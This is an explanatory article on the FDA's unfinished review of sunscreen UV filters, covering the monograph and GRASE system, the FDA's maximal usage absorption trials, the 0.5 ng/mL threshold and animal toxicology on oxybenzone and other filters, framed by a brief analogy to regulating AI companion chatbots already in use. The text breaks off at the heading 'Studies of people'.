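# The FDA's Review of Sunscreen Filters and What It Suggests for Reviewing AI Products Already in Use

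## How sunscreens are sold in the United States without individual approval

Sunscreen is a non-prescription drug in the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal medicines regulator, decides which active ingredients manufacturers may use. In February 2019 the agency reviewed the sixteen ingredients on its list and found enough evidence of safety for two of them, zinc oxide and titanium dioxide. It judged that the risks of two others, aminobenzoic acid (PABA) and trolamine salicylate, outweighed their benefits. For the remaining twelve, including oxybenzone and avobenzone, the FDA (2019) said that the public record did not contain enough data to decide. It asked for more studies, left the products on sale and said it had not concluded that these ingredients were unsafe. FDA researchers then showed that several of the twelve enter the bloodstream, but by June 2026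 the agency had still not finalized its 2019 proposal. Regulators of artificial intelligence are in a similar position with products such as companion chatbots, which are AI systems that people use for continuing emotional or social conversation. In both cases, very large numbers of people started using a product before there was good evidence about harms that would develop slowly, and someone has to decide what happens to the product while researchers gather that evidence.

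### Drug or cosmetic

A sunscreen's active ingredients are UV filters, which absorb, reflect or scatter ultraviolet radiation at wavelengths between 290 and 400 nanometres. Organic (carbon-based) filters such as oxybenzone mainly absorb it. Zinc oxide and titanium dioxide are the mineral filters. Manufacturers usually combine two or more filters in a product, partly to protect against both UVB, the main cause of sunburn, and UVA, which contributes to skin cancer and early ageing. The sun protection factor, or SPF, compares the amount of ultraviolet radiation that burns protected skin with the amount that burns bare skin, so it mostly measures protection against UVB. A manufacturer may print "broad spectrum" on the label only if the product also passes a UVA test.

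In the United States, whether a product such as sunscreen is legally a drug depends on what its seller intends it to do. Congress defined drugs to include articles intended to prevent disease. Sunscreen makers say on their labels that the product helps prevent sunburn, and for broad spectrum products of SPF 15 or higher they may add that it lowers the risk of skin cancer when people use it as directed with other sun protection. The FDA most recently stated this reasoning in its *Final Administrative Order (OTC000039) Amending Over-the-Counter Monograph M020* (2026), which added a new filter, bemotrizinol, to the American list.

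The European Union treats sunscreen as a cosmetic, a category that covers anything people put on the outside of the body mainly to clean it, perfume it, protect it or keep it in good condition. The European Commission's *List of UV Filters Allowed in Cosmetic Products* (2025) names the permitted filters and caps their concentrations. Homosalate, for example, may make up at most 7.34 percent of a face product, and manufacturers may not use it in propellant sprays. The United States also has a list of permitted filters, which is less strict on homosalate and allows up to 15 percent. The two systems differ in the kind of proof they require, because an American sunscreen has to meet the safety and effectiveness requirements for drugs, as an antacid or a cough medicine does.

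### Rules for ingredients in place of approval for products

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States normally files a new drug application, with data from clinical trials, and waits for the FDA to approve the product. Most sunscreen makers don't have to, because of an exemption that dates from the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Congress passed the Act after a medicine containing the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol killed at least seventy-three people, but it required applications only for "new" drugs. A drug was not "new" if qualified experts generally recognized it as safe and people had already used it to a material extent and for a material time. In 1962 Congress added effectiveness to the test, which is now known as "generally recognized as safe and effective", or GRASE. A non-prescription drug with GRASE status needs no approval of its own.

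Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer who believed that a drug was not new could simply market it, as the federal judge John Sirica pointed out in *Cutler v. Kennedy* in 1979. A manufacturer who was wrong faced seizure of the goods, an injunction or prosecution. The scheme was meant to be self-policing. After 1962 the FDA had to find out how many of the drugs already on sale met the new effectiveness requirement. By 1972 it had reviewed 420 non-prescription products, out of an estimated 100,000 to 500,000.

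In 1972 the FDA began to review over-the-counter drug ingredients by therapeutic class instead of suing manufacturers product by product. *An Unofficial Legislative History of Over-the-Counter Monograph Reform* (Guo, Kingham and Spangler, 2021) explains why. Separate lawsuits would have swamped the FDA and the courts, and left many unlawful products on sale for years. Practically all of the products were mixtures of what the agency took to be about 200 active ingredients, and the same scientific evidence would apply to every product that contained a given ingredient. The expert panels eventually examined more than 700 ingredients.

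The agency would write an over-the-counter (OTC) monograph for each class, which the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a "rule book". The monograph lists the ingredients, doses, uses and label wording under which a drug in the class is GRASE. The FDA noted in a 2002 rule that a company whose product fits the monograph does not need clearance before selling it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Drugs* explains that an approved application covers one finished product, while a monograph covers active ingredients. A sunscreen maker can therefore sell a new lotion containing a listed filter without an FDA decision on that lotion. The company still has to test the lotion's SPF, follow the labelling and manufacturing rules and report serious adverse events. However, a gap in the evidence on one common filter affects every product that contains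 it.

### GRASE and the burden of proof

In the original review, panels of outside experts sorted ingredients into three categories, and the FDA used the same categories in the proposals that followed. The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the official compilation of federal agencies' rules, come to this:

- Category I holds ingredients that are GRASE under stated conditions.
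- Category II holds ingredients that the reviewers excluded because the product would not be GRASE or its label would mislead.
- Category III, the insufficient-data category, holds ingredients for which the available data do not allow a decision either way and which therefore need further testing.

From the start, the panels often found too little evidence to judge an ingredient. According to Guo and colleagues, they recommended 30 percent of ingredients for Category I, 34 percent for Category II and 36 percent for Category III, the category for insufficient evidence.

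The FDA describes ingredients in both of the last two categories as "not GRASE", but for different reasons. It put PABA in Category II because studies had found problems, including significant rates of allergic skin reactions. It put oxybenzone in Category III because the ingredient had not been studied well enough. If nothing changes, the same limits on sales will apply to both. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* on its 2021 proposal explains that once a final order on an ingredient takes effect, companies may go on selling sunscreens with that ingredient only if the agency has found it GRASE or has approved the individual product. Because someone has to show that an ingredient is safe, the FDA can find it not GRASE for lack of data, without proving harm.

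For sunscreens sold this way, safety means a low incidence of adverse reactions and significant side effects when people follow adequate directions, and a low potential for harm from abuse when the drug is widely available. The Code of Federal Regulations requires "adequate tests by methods reasonably applicable to show the drug is safe". Experience from years of sale is also part of the proof, and reviewers weigh benefits against risks. General recognition ordinarily rests on published studies, and the FDA added that for sunscreens it could not rely on safety data that the public was unable to see, such as favorable results in a company's confidential files.

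Decades of use provide strong evidence about some risks but not others. The FDA accepted long marketing history as a reason to ask for fewer animal studies than it would want for a new drug. It concentrated on cancer and on harm to reproduction and development, because ordinary use does not readily reveal them. Someone who gets a rash from a new lotion can make the connection the same day, but nobody will trace a tumour to one ingredient when it appears twenty years later in a person who used a dozen brands.

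In 1977 the FDA adopted a formal scheme for products in Category III, the category for insufficient data. After the agency issued a final monograph, a manufacturer could keep selling a Category III product if it notified the FDA within 60 days that it would run the necessary studies and started testing by a set date. If the FDA did not receive notice of either step, the ingredient moved to Category II. Three consumers sued, and Judge Sirica ruled in 1979 that the FDA could not authorize such sales. Under the Act, a drug either was generally recognized as safe and effective or needed approval, and Congress had provided no status in between. He also held that the FDA could still informally decline to act against the sellers, and he conceded that this might let it do indirectly what it could not do by formal order.

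The FDA withdrew the scheme, ending both the permission to sell and the automatic penalty for failing to start the studies. It relied instead on enforcement discretion, a stated policy of leaving most products alone while it finished its reviews. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 1987. The change also left manufacturers less secure because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the agency could change its mind about enforcement at any time.

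The 1979 case also shows how unusual the sunscreen dispute is. The FDA told the court then that in practice Category III would contain only ingredients whose effectiveness was in doubt, because it dealt with safety problems separately as they came to light. For the twelve sunscreen filters, by contrast, the open question is safety, and the agency has said it sees no need to revisit their effectiveness.

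### From the 1972 review to the 2021 proposal

The first monograph, for antacids, took a little over two years. Sunscreen has taken more than fifty, and the main steps were these:

- In May 1972 the FDA established its review of non-prescription drugs, and that December it called for data on sunscreens. An expert panel reported in 1978 and recommended 21 filters as GRASE.
- In May 1999 the agency published a final sunscreen monograph with sixteen filters. It postponed the effective date and then, in December 2001, stayed the monograph (suspended it indefinitely) to settle questions about labelling and testing.
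- In June 2011 it gave notice that it would ask for more safety data on individual filters.
- In November 2014 Congress passed the Sunscreen Innovation Act, which gave the FDA five years to put a final monograph into effect.
- In February 2019 the FDA published the proposed rule that placed twelve filters in the insufficient-data category.
- In May 2019 and January 2020 its researchers published two absorption trials. As *Practical application of the interim internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)* records, these covered seven filters, six of which are among the twelve.
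- In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that also replaced the slow rulemaking process for monographs with administrative orders and brought the 1999 list of filters into force.
- In September 2021 the FDA issued a proposed order that, as Livornese (2021), in *FDA Issues First Orders and More Under the CARES Act*, noted, matched the 2019 proposal in substance.

The FDA proposed the rule asking for safety data in February 2019, and the first trial paper reporting sunscreen in volunteers' blood appeared in May, though people often tell the story in the reverse order. *Our Commitment to Healthy Skin*, a statement by the Personal Care Products Council, the manufacturers' trade association, also puts the rule first, and the council objects to much of the testing. The FDA had already proposed a testing programme to an outside advisory committee in September 2014, and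 the committee agreed that it was a good starting point. The programme included a maximal usage trial, in which volunteers apply a skin product at the highest use its label allows and researchers measure how much reaches the blood. The trials therefore supplied some of the evidence the agency had already decided it needed, and their results supported its earlier request.

The FDA made the request because of earlier research and a change in how people use sunscreen. Published studies had found oxybenzone in breast milk, amniotic fluid, urine and blood plasma, and suggested that more of it passes through the skin than scientists had thought. The FDA found little or no absorption data for nearly all of the twelve filters. It did not consider the new findings enough by themselves to show that the products were unsafe, but it had so little toxicology data to interpret them with that it could no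 longer call the ingredients GRASE.

Meanwhile, people's exposure to sunscreen had grown far beyond what the original reviewers had considered. Sunscreen was first used by military personnel in the Second World War and then by fair-skinned people on beaches. By 2019, health authorities were urging nearly everyone to use it, and manufacturers were adding UV filters to make-up, moisturisers and lipstick. The highest SPF that the FDA or its advisers proposed to allow on a label had risen from 15 in 1978 to 50+ in 2011, and manufacturers reached the higher numbers by combining more filters at greater concentrations. The directions on the 1978 panel's label were to apply sunscreen liberally and reapply it after swimming or heavy sweating. By 2019, the FDA required directions to use it regularly and reapply it at least every two hours.

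## The absorption trials and the 0.5 ng/mL threshold

People once commonly believed that medicines applied to the skin did not enter the body in amounts that mattered, and laboratories could not always measure such small amounts. As laboratory methods improved, the FDA began to ask for absorption data. Since the mid-1990s, companies seeking approval for a new skin medicine have run maximal usage trials as part of their applications. The 2019 proposal extended this requirement to sunscreen filters.

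### How a maximal usage trial works

The main barrier to absorption is the stratum corneum, the fatty outermost layer of the skin. How much of a filter gets through depends partly on the filter and partly on the product's other ingredients. Alcohol, for example, helps other substances through. A filter on the monograph may also appear in many different products. The FDA's *Maximal Usage Trials for Topically Applied Active Ingredients Being Considered for Inclusion* (2019) therefore recommends testing at least four formulations that are likely to give high absorption. The company chooses them by testing candidates on skin from human cadavers. Each formulation should contain the filter at the highest concentration the monograph would allow, and normally no other filter.

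Staff weigh the product and spread it on volunteers with healthy skin. In the FDA's own trials they used 2 milligrams per square centimetre, the amount laboratories use to test how well a sunscreen works. They cover at least 75 percent of the body, roughly the area a swimsuit leaves bare. The volunteers in the larger FDA trial had an average body surface of 1.9 square metres, so one coat took about 28.5 grams of sunscreen. Staff apply another coat every two hours, as the label directs, and four coats a day come to about 114 grams. They continue for several days, ideally until the filter reaches a steady state in the blood, when the body removes it as fast as it absorbs more.

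The researchers take blood after the first dose, at steady state and for some time after the last dose to work out the filter's peak level, when it occurs and how quickly the filter disappears. The FDA's laboratory measured the filters in plasma, the liquid part of blood, using liquid chromatography with tandem mass spectrometry, which separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by the masses of their fragments. The assay has to detect 0.5 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL), or half a billionth of a gram per millilitre, with confidence. The FDA's laboratory could quantify levels as low as 0.2 or 0.4 ng/mL, depending on the filter.

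Toxicologists mainly use the result to calculate a margin of safety. They divide the highest dose that caused no harm in animals by the human exposure measured in the trial. The FDA takes the exposure figure from the upper end of the volunteers' range so that the margin covers people who absorb more than average. The agency has also considered using the most easily absorbed formulation as a benchmark. The maker of a new lotion would then test it on cadaver skin to show that it lets through no more of the filter than the benchmark does.

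### The 2019 pilot

FDA researchers tried the method on sunscreen in July and August 2018. Matta, Zusterzeel, Pilli and colleagues described the trial in *Effect of Sunscreen Application Under Maximal Use Conditions on Plasma Concentration* (2019). They randomly assigned 24 healthy adults to one of four products already on sale: two sprays, a lotion and a cream. Three men and three women used each product. The participants stayed in a clinic, out of the sun, for up to seven days. Staff applied the sunscreen four times a day for four days and took 30 blood samples from each person over the week.

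The researchers measured avobenzone, oxybenzone, octocrylene and ecamsule. Companies sell ecamsule under individual approvals, so it is not one of the twelve filters in the insufficient-data category. The main outcome was the peak blood level of avobenzone, one of the most important UVA filters on the American list. There were no earlier measurements of avobenzone in blood.

All four filters reached the blood. The average peak for avobenzone ranged from 1.8 ng/mL for the cream to 4.3 for the lotion. Octocrylene averaged 2.9 to 7.8 at its peak, and ecamsule 1.5. Oxybenzone was much higher, at 169.3 to 209.6 ng/mL. (These averages are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high readings than ordinary averages are.) Everyone who used a product with oxybenzone had more than 0.5 ng/mL of it in their blood within two hours, before the second coat. Nearly three days after the last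 coat, the average oxybenzone level was still above 20 ng/mL.

The pilot did not meet all the requirements of a full maximal usage trial. It used commercial products that each contained several filters, and its groups were small. Matta said in his slides for *The FDA Sunscreen Study*, a talk he gave after the results came out, that six people were enough to detect absorption but too few to measure how it changes with age. He also listed what the researchers still had to learn, including the effect of a single application, how long the filters take to leave the body, the levels in children and the filters' toxicity.

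### The 2020 trial

By the time the pilot appeared in print, the researchers had already run a second trial, in January and February 2019, at a clinic in West Bend, Wisconsin. Matta, Florian, Zusterzeel and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of Sunscreen Application on Plasma Concentration of Sunscreen Active Ingredients* (2020). They randomly assigned 48 healthy adults to a lotion, an aerosol spray, a non-aerosol spray or a pump spray, with twelve people in each group. As in the pilot, they used 2 milligrams per square centimetre on 75 percent of the body. Staff applied the product only once on the first day, so that the researchers could see the effect of a single coat, then four times a day, two hours apart, for the next three days, for a total of 13 applications.

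The researchers took 34 blood samples from each participant over 21 days, the last about 17 days after the final application. They measured six of the twelve filters. No sample taken before the first application contained a measurable amount of any filter, so the later readings came from the trial products. Forty-four people completed the trial. The table gives the average peak levels, with a dash where the product did not contain the filter.

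| Filter | Lotion (ng/mL) | Aerosol spray | Non-aerosol spray | Pump spray | Peak after one application, across products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxybenzone | 258.1 | 180.1 | – | – | 85.4 to 94.2 |
| Homosalate | – | 23.1 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 3.8 to 7.6 |
| Octinoxate | – | – | 7.9 | 5.2 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Octocrylene | 7.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | – | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Avobenzone | 7.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
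| Octisalate | – | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 0.7 to 1.4 |

A single coat brought the average peak blood concentration above 0.5 ng/mL for every filter in every product. All 24 people who received oxybenzone passed that level within two hours. Avobenzone took longer to build up, but 23 hours after the first application 41 of the 48 participants were above 0.5 ng/mL. A few people stayed below the threshold on the first day, including two users of the pump spray whose blood contained no measurable octisalate.

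Peak levels varied widely among the twelve people who used the lotion, from 131.3 to 498.1 ng/mL for oxybenzone and from 2.9 to 28.0 ng/mL for avobenzone. A lotion with the same composition had been tested in the pilot, where oxybenzone averaged 169.3 ng/mL. In the second trial it averaged 258.1 ng/mL, about 50% higher, after three fewer applications. Because the groups had only six and twelve people, both averages are loose estimates for the wider population.

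The filters also stayed in the blood much longer than the four days of use. Researchers could still assess 23 people for oxybenzone on day 21, and 22 of them had more than 0.5 ng/mL in their blood, although average levels had fallen to 1.3 ng/mL for the lotion and 2.0 ng/mL for the aerosol. For homosalate, 17 of 31 people were above 0.5 ng/mL on day 21. Most participants were still above that level for octocrylene on day 10 and for avobenzone, octisalate and octinoxate on day 7.

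One likely explanation is that the skin stores the filters and releases them slowly. The researchers pressed adhesive tape to each person's lower back six times in a row, which lifts off some of the outer skin. They found all six filters in the samples on day 7, and smaller amounts on day 14, even though the participants had showered every morning in the clinic. To confirm this explanation, researchers would have to inject the filters into volunteers, bypassing the skin, and measure how quickly the body removes them.

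The average half-life, the time it takes for the blood level to fall by half, ranged from 27 to 157 hours, depending on the filter and product. For oxybenzone it was about 79 hours, compared with 24 to 31 in the pilot, probably because the second trial followed the slow decline for two weeks longer. With half-lives of several days, blood levels may still be rising after four days of use. *Practical application of the interim internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)*, a paper by industry scientists, lists this as a possible source of uncertainty. Someone who applied sunscreen at the same rate throughout a two-week holiday could therefore reach higher levels than the trial recorded.

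### Where 0.5 ng/mL comes from

The FDA's figure of 0.5 ng/mL comes from a general method for dealing with chemicals that nobody has studied much. Toxicologists estimate an intake so low that even a substance of unknown toxicity would be unlikely to cause harm, and call it the threshold of toxicological concern. The FDA first adopted the idea in a 1995 rule on substances that migrate from packaging into food. International guidance on impurities in medicines that might damage DNA later recommended a threshold of 1.5 micrograms a day. To turn this into a blood level, the FDA assumed that an adult has about 3 litres of plasma:

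1.5 µg ÷ 3 L = 1,500 ng ÷ 3,000 mL = 0.5 ng/mL

The FDA estimates that one dose of an unknown chemical would carry a cancer risk below 1 in 100,000 if its plasma level stayed under about 0.5 ng/mL. The conversion from intake to plasma level is crude because it treats a whole day's intake as if it were all in the plasma at once, whereas some of the chemical moves into other tissues and the body breaks some of it down. The pilot's researchers said the method might not suit chemicals with other effects on the body. They thought it acceptable for sunscreen filters because long human use and the rest of the toxicology programme would provide further evidence.

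In the sunscreen review the figure is a waiver threshold. If a filter stays below 0.5 ng/mL at steady state, and the other toxicology gives no sign of trouble, the FDA expects that the manufacturer can leave out some of the animal studies:

- a study of cancer from exposure throughout the body,
- a study of fertility and early embryonic development,
- a study in rats of harm before and after birth.

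The manufacturer still has to study fetal development in rats and rabbits. It also has to apply the filter to the skin of mice or rats for two years and look for tumours, unless it can show that the filter does not reach the living layers of the skin. A filter above the threshold generally needs the full set of studies. Some filters can stay near or below it. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported that bemotrizinol, the newly permitted filter, rarely exceeded the threshold in its maximal usage trial.

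The average peak blood level of oxybenzone from the lotion was 258.1 ng/mL, about 516 times the threshold. Avobenzone, at 3.3 to 7.1 ng/mL, was about 7 to 14 times the threshold. Neither filter comes close to qualifying for the waiver, which is a reason to run the animal studies. These multiples don't measure how dangerous the filters are, because the threshold is the same for every chemical and two chemicals at the same blood level can differ enormously in toxicity. To judge whether 258 ng/mL of oxybenzone matters, toxicologists need to know the level at which it starts to harm animals. In *Shedding New Light on Sunscreen Absorption*, senior FDA officials Woodcock and Michele wrote that without further testing the agency did not know what levels of absorption it could consider safe.

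The industry scientists, who worked for Beiersdorf, Procter & Gamble, L'Oréal and the trade body Cosmetics Europe, compared the results of both trials with a much higher proposed limit of 1 micromole per litre of plasma, or about 228 ng/mL for oxybenzone. The lotion's average peak for oxybenzone was 1.13 times this limit, and the averages for the other six filters were less than a tenth of it. They added that about 99 percent of oxybenzone in plasma binds to proteins, so the concentration of unbound oxybenzone, which may be what acts on the body, would be much lower.

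The FDA's threshold covers the cancer risk from a compound that could turn out to damage DNA, while the industry scientists' threshold covers effects other than cancer. Toxicologists may apply the second only after they have ruled out DNA damage, accumulation in the body over years and strong effects on the receptors for sex hormones. The comparison also left out metabolites, the substances into which the body converts a filter, because the FDA trials had not measured them. Even so, *Targeting Melanin Production*, a review of skin-lightening ingredients, notes that the European Commission's scientific committee on consumer safety has introduced the 1 micromole figure into its guidance on cosmetics.

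Absorption also looks small as a percentage of the amount applied. *Comprehensive review of avobenzone butyl methoxydibenzoylmethane toxicology data and human exposure assessment* (2025) puts the absorbed share of avobenzone at 0.59 percent or less. But under the conditions of the 2020 trial, a person wearing a product with 3 percent avobenzone had about 3.4 grams of avobenzone applied in a day, and 0.59 percent of that is about 20 milligrams. The pilot's researchers said they measured blood levels because people apply so much sunscreen that even 0.1 percent absorption could mean milligrams a day.

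### Full-label use and ordinary use

Critics of the pilot objected that hardly anyone uses sunscreen in this way. The Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects expert comments for journalists, published a response by Brian Diffey, an emeritus professor of photobiology at Newcastle University who had developed a UVA rating for sunscreens with the retailer Boots. He said that each volunteer had used the equivalent of two standard bottles in four days, while people who use sunscreen typically use about one bottle a year. He estimated ordinary daily use at about a tenth of the trial dose and concluded that, at that level, three of the four filters would fall below the threshold. Colin Berry, a pathologist at Queen Mary University of London, thought that researchers should first test sunscreen as people actually use it. The Personal Care Products Council also said that the amounts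 in the trial might not reflect normal use.

Diffey's calculation assumes that blood levels fall in proportion to the dose. Even if they do, the calculation supports the objection for only some of the filters. A tenth of the pilot's averages would be below 0.5 ng/mL for avobenzone and ecamsule. Octocrylene would range from 0.29 to 0.78 ng/mL, with three of the four products above the threshold, and oxybenzone would still be more than 30 times the threshold. The second trial weakened the objection further by showing that one coat could bring all six filters above 0.5 ng/mL, although a coat that thick over most of the body is still much more sunscreen than people put on their faces before work.

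Woodcock and Michele gave two reasons for testing the maximum dose. They wrote that exposure close to the trial's level is common during outdoor activities, including among pregnant women and young children, and that measuring absorption at the highest dose the label permits is a standard step in checking the safety of any drug. The GRASE standard supports their position because it concerns safety when people follow the directions. Manufacturers also measure SPF at 2 milligrams per square centimetre, so a company that defends its product by saying customers apply far less is also conceding that those customers do not get the protection on the label.

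The FDA's choice of dose therefore seems right for deciding which filters belong on the list. Diffey's point is more relevant to whether an ordinary user should worry, and the researchers largely agreed with him about that. They wrote in both papers that the results were no reason to stop using sunscreen.

In some respects the trials may have understated absorption in ordinary life. The volunteers stayed indoors, and heat, sunlight and humidity may change how quickly a filter passes through the skin. The researchers excluded people with sunburned or broken skin and did not test children, who have more skin relative to their size and so may absorb more. The FDA prefers to test adults first and would consider a trial in young children if the margin of safety for adults was small.

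Neither trial was blinded, since volunteers can tell a spray from a lotion. This matters little for laboratory measurements, but it makes the reports of side effects harder to interpret, as does the lack of a comparison group without sunscreen. In the second trial, 14 of the 48 participants developed a rash, and the investigators attributed no serious reactions to the product. The Personal Care Products Council and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (2020) accepted that all six filters had entered the blood, but said that this did not suggest a safety issue, citing the lack of serious reactions and decades of use. The FDA (2020) agreed that absorption does not make an ingredient unsafe, but called for further testing by the industry, especially on long-term use. Neither trial was large or long enough to detect harms from such use.

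## What is known about harm and benefit

Finding a filter in the blood is the first step towards showing that it does harm. The filter must also be biologically active at the concentration it reaches, and that activity must be strong enough to injure the body. Toxicologists usually look for injury in animals and then ask whether it also occurs in people. The FDA's trials established that the body absorbs oxybenzone, homosalate, octocrylene and avobenzone. Researchers have a good deal of evidence on the later steps for oxybenzone and much less for the other three.

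The table below draws mainly on *Literature search and summaries of seven sunscreen active ingredients* (2025), a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medicines regulator. The TGA did not have the original study reports, so it relied on published assessments and on summaries that manufacturers had filed under European chemicals law. Its literature search ended in March 2023.

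| Filter | Activity in cells | Effects in animals | Internal effects in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxybenzone | Acts on sex hormone receptors | Slower growth and kidney damage at high doses; uncertain tumour findings | Inconsistent associations |
| Homosalate | Conflicting hormone results; some DNA damage | Kidney changes in one unreliable study; no cancer study | No outcome studies reported |
| Octocrylene | Very weak hormone activity | Thyroid changes and smaller litters at high doses; no cancer study | No outcome studies reported |
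| Avobenzone | Inactive at sex hormone receptors | Reversible liver changes at a high dose; no cancer study | No outcome studies reported |

### Activity in cells

Most of the concern is about hormones. The National Toxicology Program, a US government programme that tests chemicals, noted in 2022 that oxybenzone and its metabolites can activate the estrogen receptor and block the receptor for androgens, the male sex hormones, in laboratory screening tests. It is harder to tell whether this happens at the levels found in sunscreen users. The TGA cites a 2020 study by Majhi and colleagues in which oxybenzone damaged DNA in cells with estrogen receptors at concentrations of 1 and 5 micromoles per litre. The lower concentration is slightly below the average peak plasma level in people who used the lotion in the FDA's second trial, so the concentrations in the cell study appear realistic. But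 most of the oxybenzone in plasma binds to proteins, so cells in the body may be exposed to much less of it than cells in a dish.

The other three filters act weakly on these receptors or not at all. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 tests that octocrylene had a very weak effect on the estrogen receptor. Avobenzone and homosalate activated neither receptor, although computer models had predicted that homosalate would affect both. Filters might also act in other ways. Rehfeld and colleagues found in 2018 that all four made calcium flow into human sperm cells, as the hormone progesterone does. They suggested that this could impair fertility by triggering a step in fertilisation too early, and said that other researchers would need to confirm the result in the body.

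Homosalate also damaged DNA in human white blood cells and in a line of human breast cancer cells, although it passed the standard bacterial test for mutations. Some of the damage appeared at concentrations that were also poisoning the cells, which makes it hard to interpret. The damage still matters to the argument over thresholds, because the industry scientists' higher limit does not apply to chemicals that damage DNA.

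The blood level of octocrylene may be a poor measure of exposure to it. Hiller and colleagues (2018) applied a commercial lotion to 20 people and measured both octocrylene and its main metabolite. The metabolite, which the FDA did not measure in its trials, reached an average peak of 570 ng/mL in plasma, nearly fifty times the peak for octocrylene.

### Two years of oxybenzone in rats and mice

The National Cancer Institute nominated oxybenzone for toxicology testing in 1979, because many people were using it and nobody had tested whether it caused cancer. The results appeared in May 2020, more than a year after the FDA's proposed rule, in the National Toxicology Program's *NTP Technical Report on the Toxicology and Carcinogenesis Studies of 2-Hydroxy-4-methoxybenzophenone* (2020). (The long name is the chemical name for oxybenzone.)

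Researchers gave rats and mice feed containing oxybenzone at 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 parts per million, and gave control groups feed without it. They assessed about 50 males and 50 females at each level for tumours. The rats' exposure began in the womb and continued for two years after weaning, and the mice ate the feed for two years. The average daily dose ranged from 58 to 632 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats and from 109 to 1,278 in mice. The researchers put oxybenzone in the feed rather than on the skin because skin application would have required shaving young animals, which also lick themselves and each other.

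Three kinds of tumour were more common in some of the exposed rats. The table gives the number of animals affected out of 50.

| Tumour | Control | 1,000 ppm | 3,000 ppm | 10,000 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant meningioma of the brain, males | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C-cell adenoma of the thyroid, females | 5 | 11 | 17 | 10 |
| Stromal polyp of the uterus, females | 8 | 15 | 18 | 10 |

Meningiomas grow in the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The thyroid adenomas and uterine polyps are benign growths.

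The programme grades each experiment as showing clear, some, equivocal or no evidence that a chemical causes cancer, or as inadequate to tell. It graded both rat experiments "equivocal", which means they showed a marginal increase in tumours that may be related to the chemical. It found no evidence that oxybenzone causes cancer in male or female mice, and the chemical did not cause mutations in the programme's bacterial tests.

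There were reasons to take the rat tumours seriously. Malignant meningiomas had not occurred in the control groups of six earlier studies. Another male in the 3,000 ppm group had one in the spinal cord. Pathologists examined spinal cords only in rats with neurological signs, so they may have missed others. Thyroid adenomas occurred in 34 percent of the 3,000 ppm females, compared with 4 to 22 percent of females in earlier control groups.

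However, the tumours did not increase steadily with the dose, and no male at the highest dose had a meningioma. There were also only three cases. If three tumours occurred at random among 100 rats, half of them exposed, all three would be in exposed rats about 12 percent of the time. A study that examines dozens of tissues will find some differences by chance. For example, female mice on 1,000 ppm had significantly more benign tumours of the Harderian gland, which lies behind the eye, but the rate was within the range for earlier control groups and the programme did not attribute it to oxybenzone.

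Females at the highest dose ended the study 24 percent lighter than the controls, and the programme thought this might explain why they had fewer mammary tumours. If lower weight also suppressed other kinds of tumour, the lack of a steady increase with dose would be weaker evidence against an effect.

The doses were much closer to human exposure than they look. The National Toxicology Program estimated that rats eating feed with 3,000 to 30,000 ppm had between 0.1 and 4 times as much oxybenzone in their plasma as people who repeatedly applied it to their skin at the thickness used in the FDA's trials. The two-year study used no more than 10,000 ppm because higher doses would have reduced the animals' weight too much. Toxicologists normally want animals to receive far more of a chemical than people do, because small risks are hard to detect in a group of 50. A chemical that gave 2 percent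 of rats a tumour would produce no tumours in a group of 50 about 36 percent of the time. The studies therefore make a large cancer risk from oxybenzone less likely but don't rule out a small one.

The mice did have non-cancerous changes. Of the 50 males on the lowest dose, 39 had abnormal liver cells, compared with 2 of 49 controls, and the highest dose affected the kidneys of nearly every male. The TGA lists changes like these and states that oxybenzone "was carcinogenic in mice", which contradicts the programme's finding.

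The TGA found no cancer studies for homosalate, octocrylene or avobenzone. Even for oxybenzone, a feeding study cannot replace the two-year skin study that the FDA also wants, because it does not show how the filter affects the skin where people apply it.

### Reproduction and growth

Earlier animal studies had suggested that oxybenzone might interfere with reproduction. In 13-week studies, rats and mice given oxybenzone had lower sperm density and longer reproductive cycles. Nakamura and colleagues (2015) fed oxybenzone to pregnant and nursing rats. At high doses, the male pups had a shorter distance between anus and genitals, a sign of reduced androgen activity in the womb, and their sperm cells developed poorly. The study had only seven or eight mothers at each dose.

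In 2022 the National Toxicology Program published a larger study that followed rats from the womb through to their own offspring. Researchers fed them up to 30,000 ppm of oxybenzone, which gave pregnant rats more than 2,600 milligrams per kilogram a day. Another group received ethinyl estradiol, a synthetic estrogen, to check that the study could detect a hormonal effect, and it produced the expected changes. Oxybenzone did not affect sperm counts, the rats' ability to mate, or the markers of development that depend on estrogen or androgens.

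The programme also found that young rats exposed to oxybenzone weighed less, which it graded as some evidence of developmental toxicity. At the highest dose, second-generation litters were slightly smaller, which it graded as equivocal evidence of reproductive toxicity. Oxybenzone also damaged the kidneys. A few exposed animals had hernias of the diaphragm and no controls did, but control animals in other studies occasionally had them. For rats, the study is good evidence against the hormone explanation, but it also shows that enough oxybenzone can harm development in some other way.

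The reproductive evidence that the TGA reports on the other three filters varies in quality. When pregnant rats received up to 1,000 milligrams of avobenzone per kilogram a day, their young had no treatment-related malformations. Octocrylene reduced the number of pups at about 550 milligrams per kilogram but not at about 160. In another rat study, octocrylene enlarged thyroid cells at 340 milligrams per kilogram.

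The only reproductive study of homosalate was unreliable because a technical error kept the rats under constant light. Males in that study had kidney changes even at the lowest dose, 60 milligrams per kilogram. Homosalate reached higher average blood levels in the FDA's second trial than octocrylene or avobenzone, so its poor animal data are a particular problem.

Scientific advisers to the European Commission have judged the evidence inconclusive on whether oxybenzone, homosalate and octocrylene disrupt hormones. They noted in their 2021 opinion on oxybenzone that studies contradicted each other and that some effects appeared only at doses far above human exposure.

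### Studies of people

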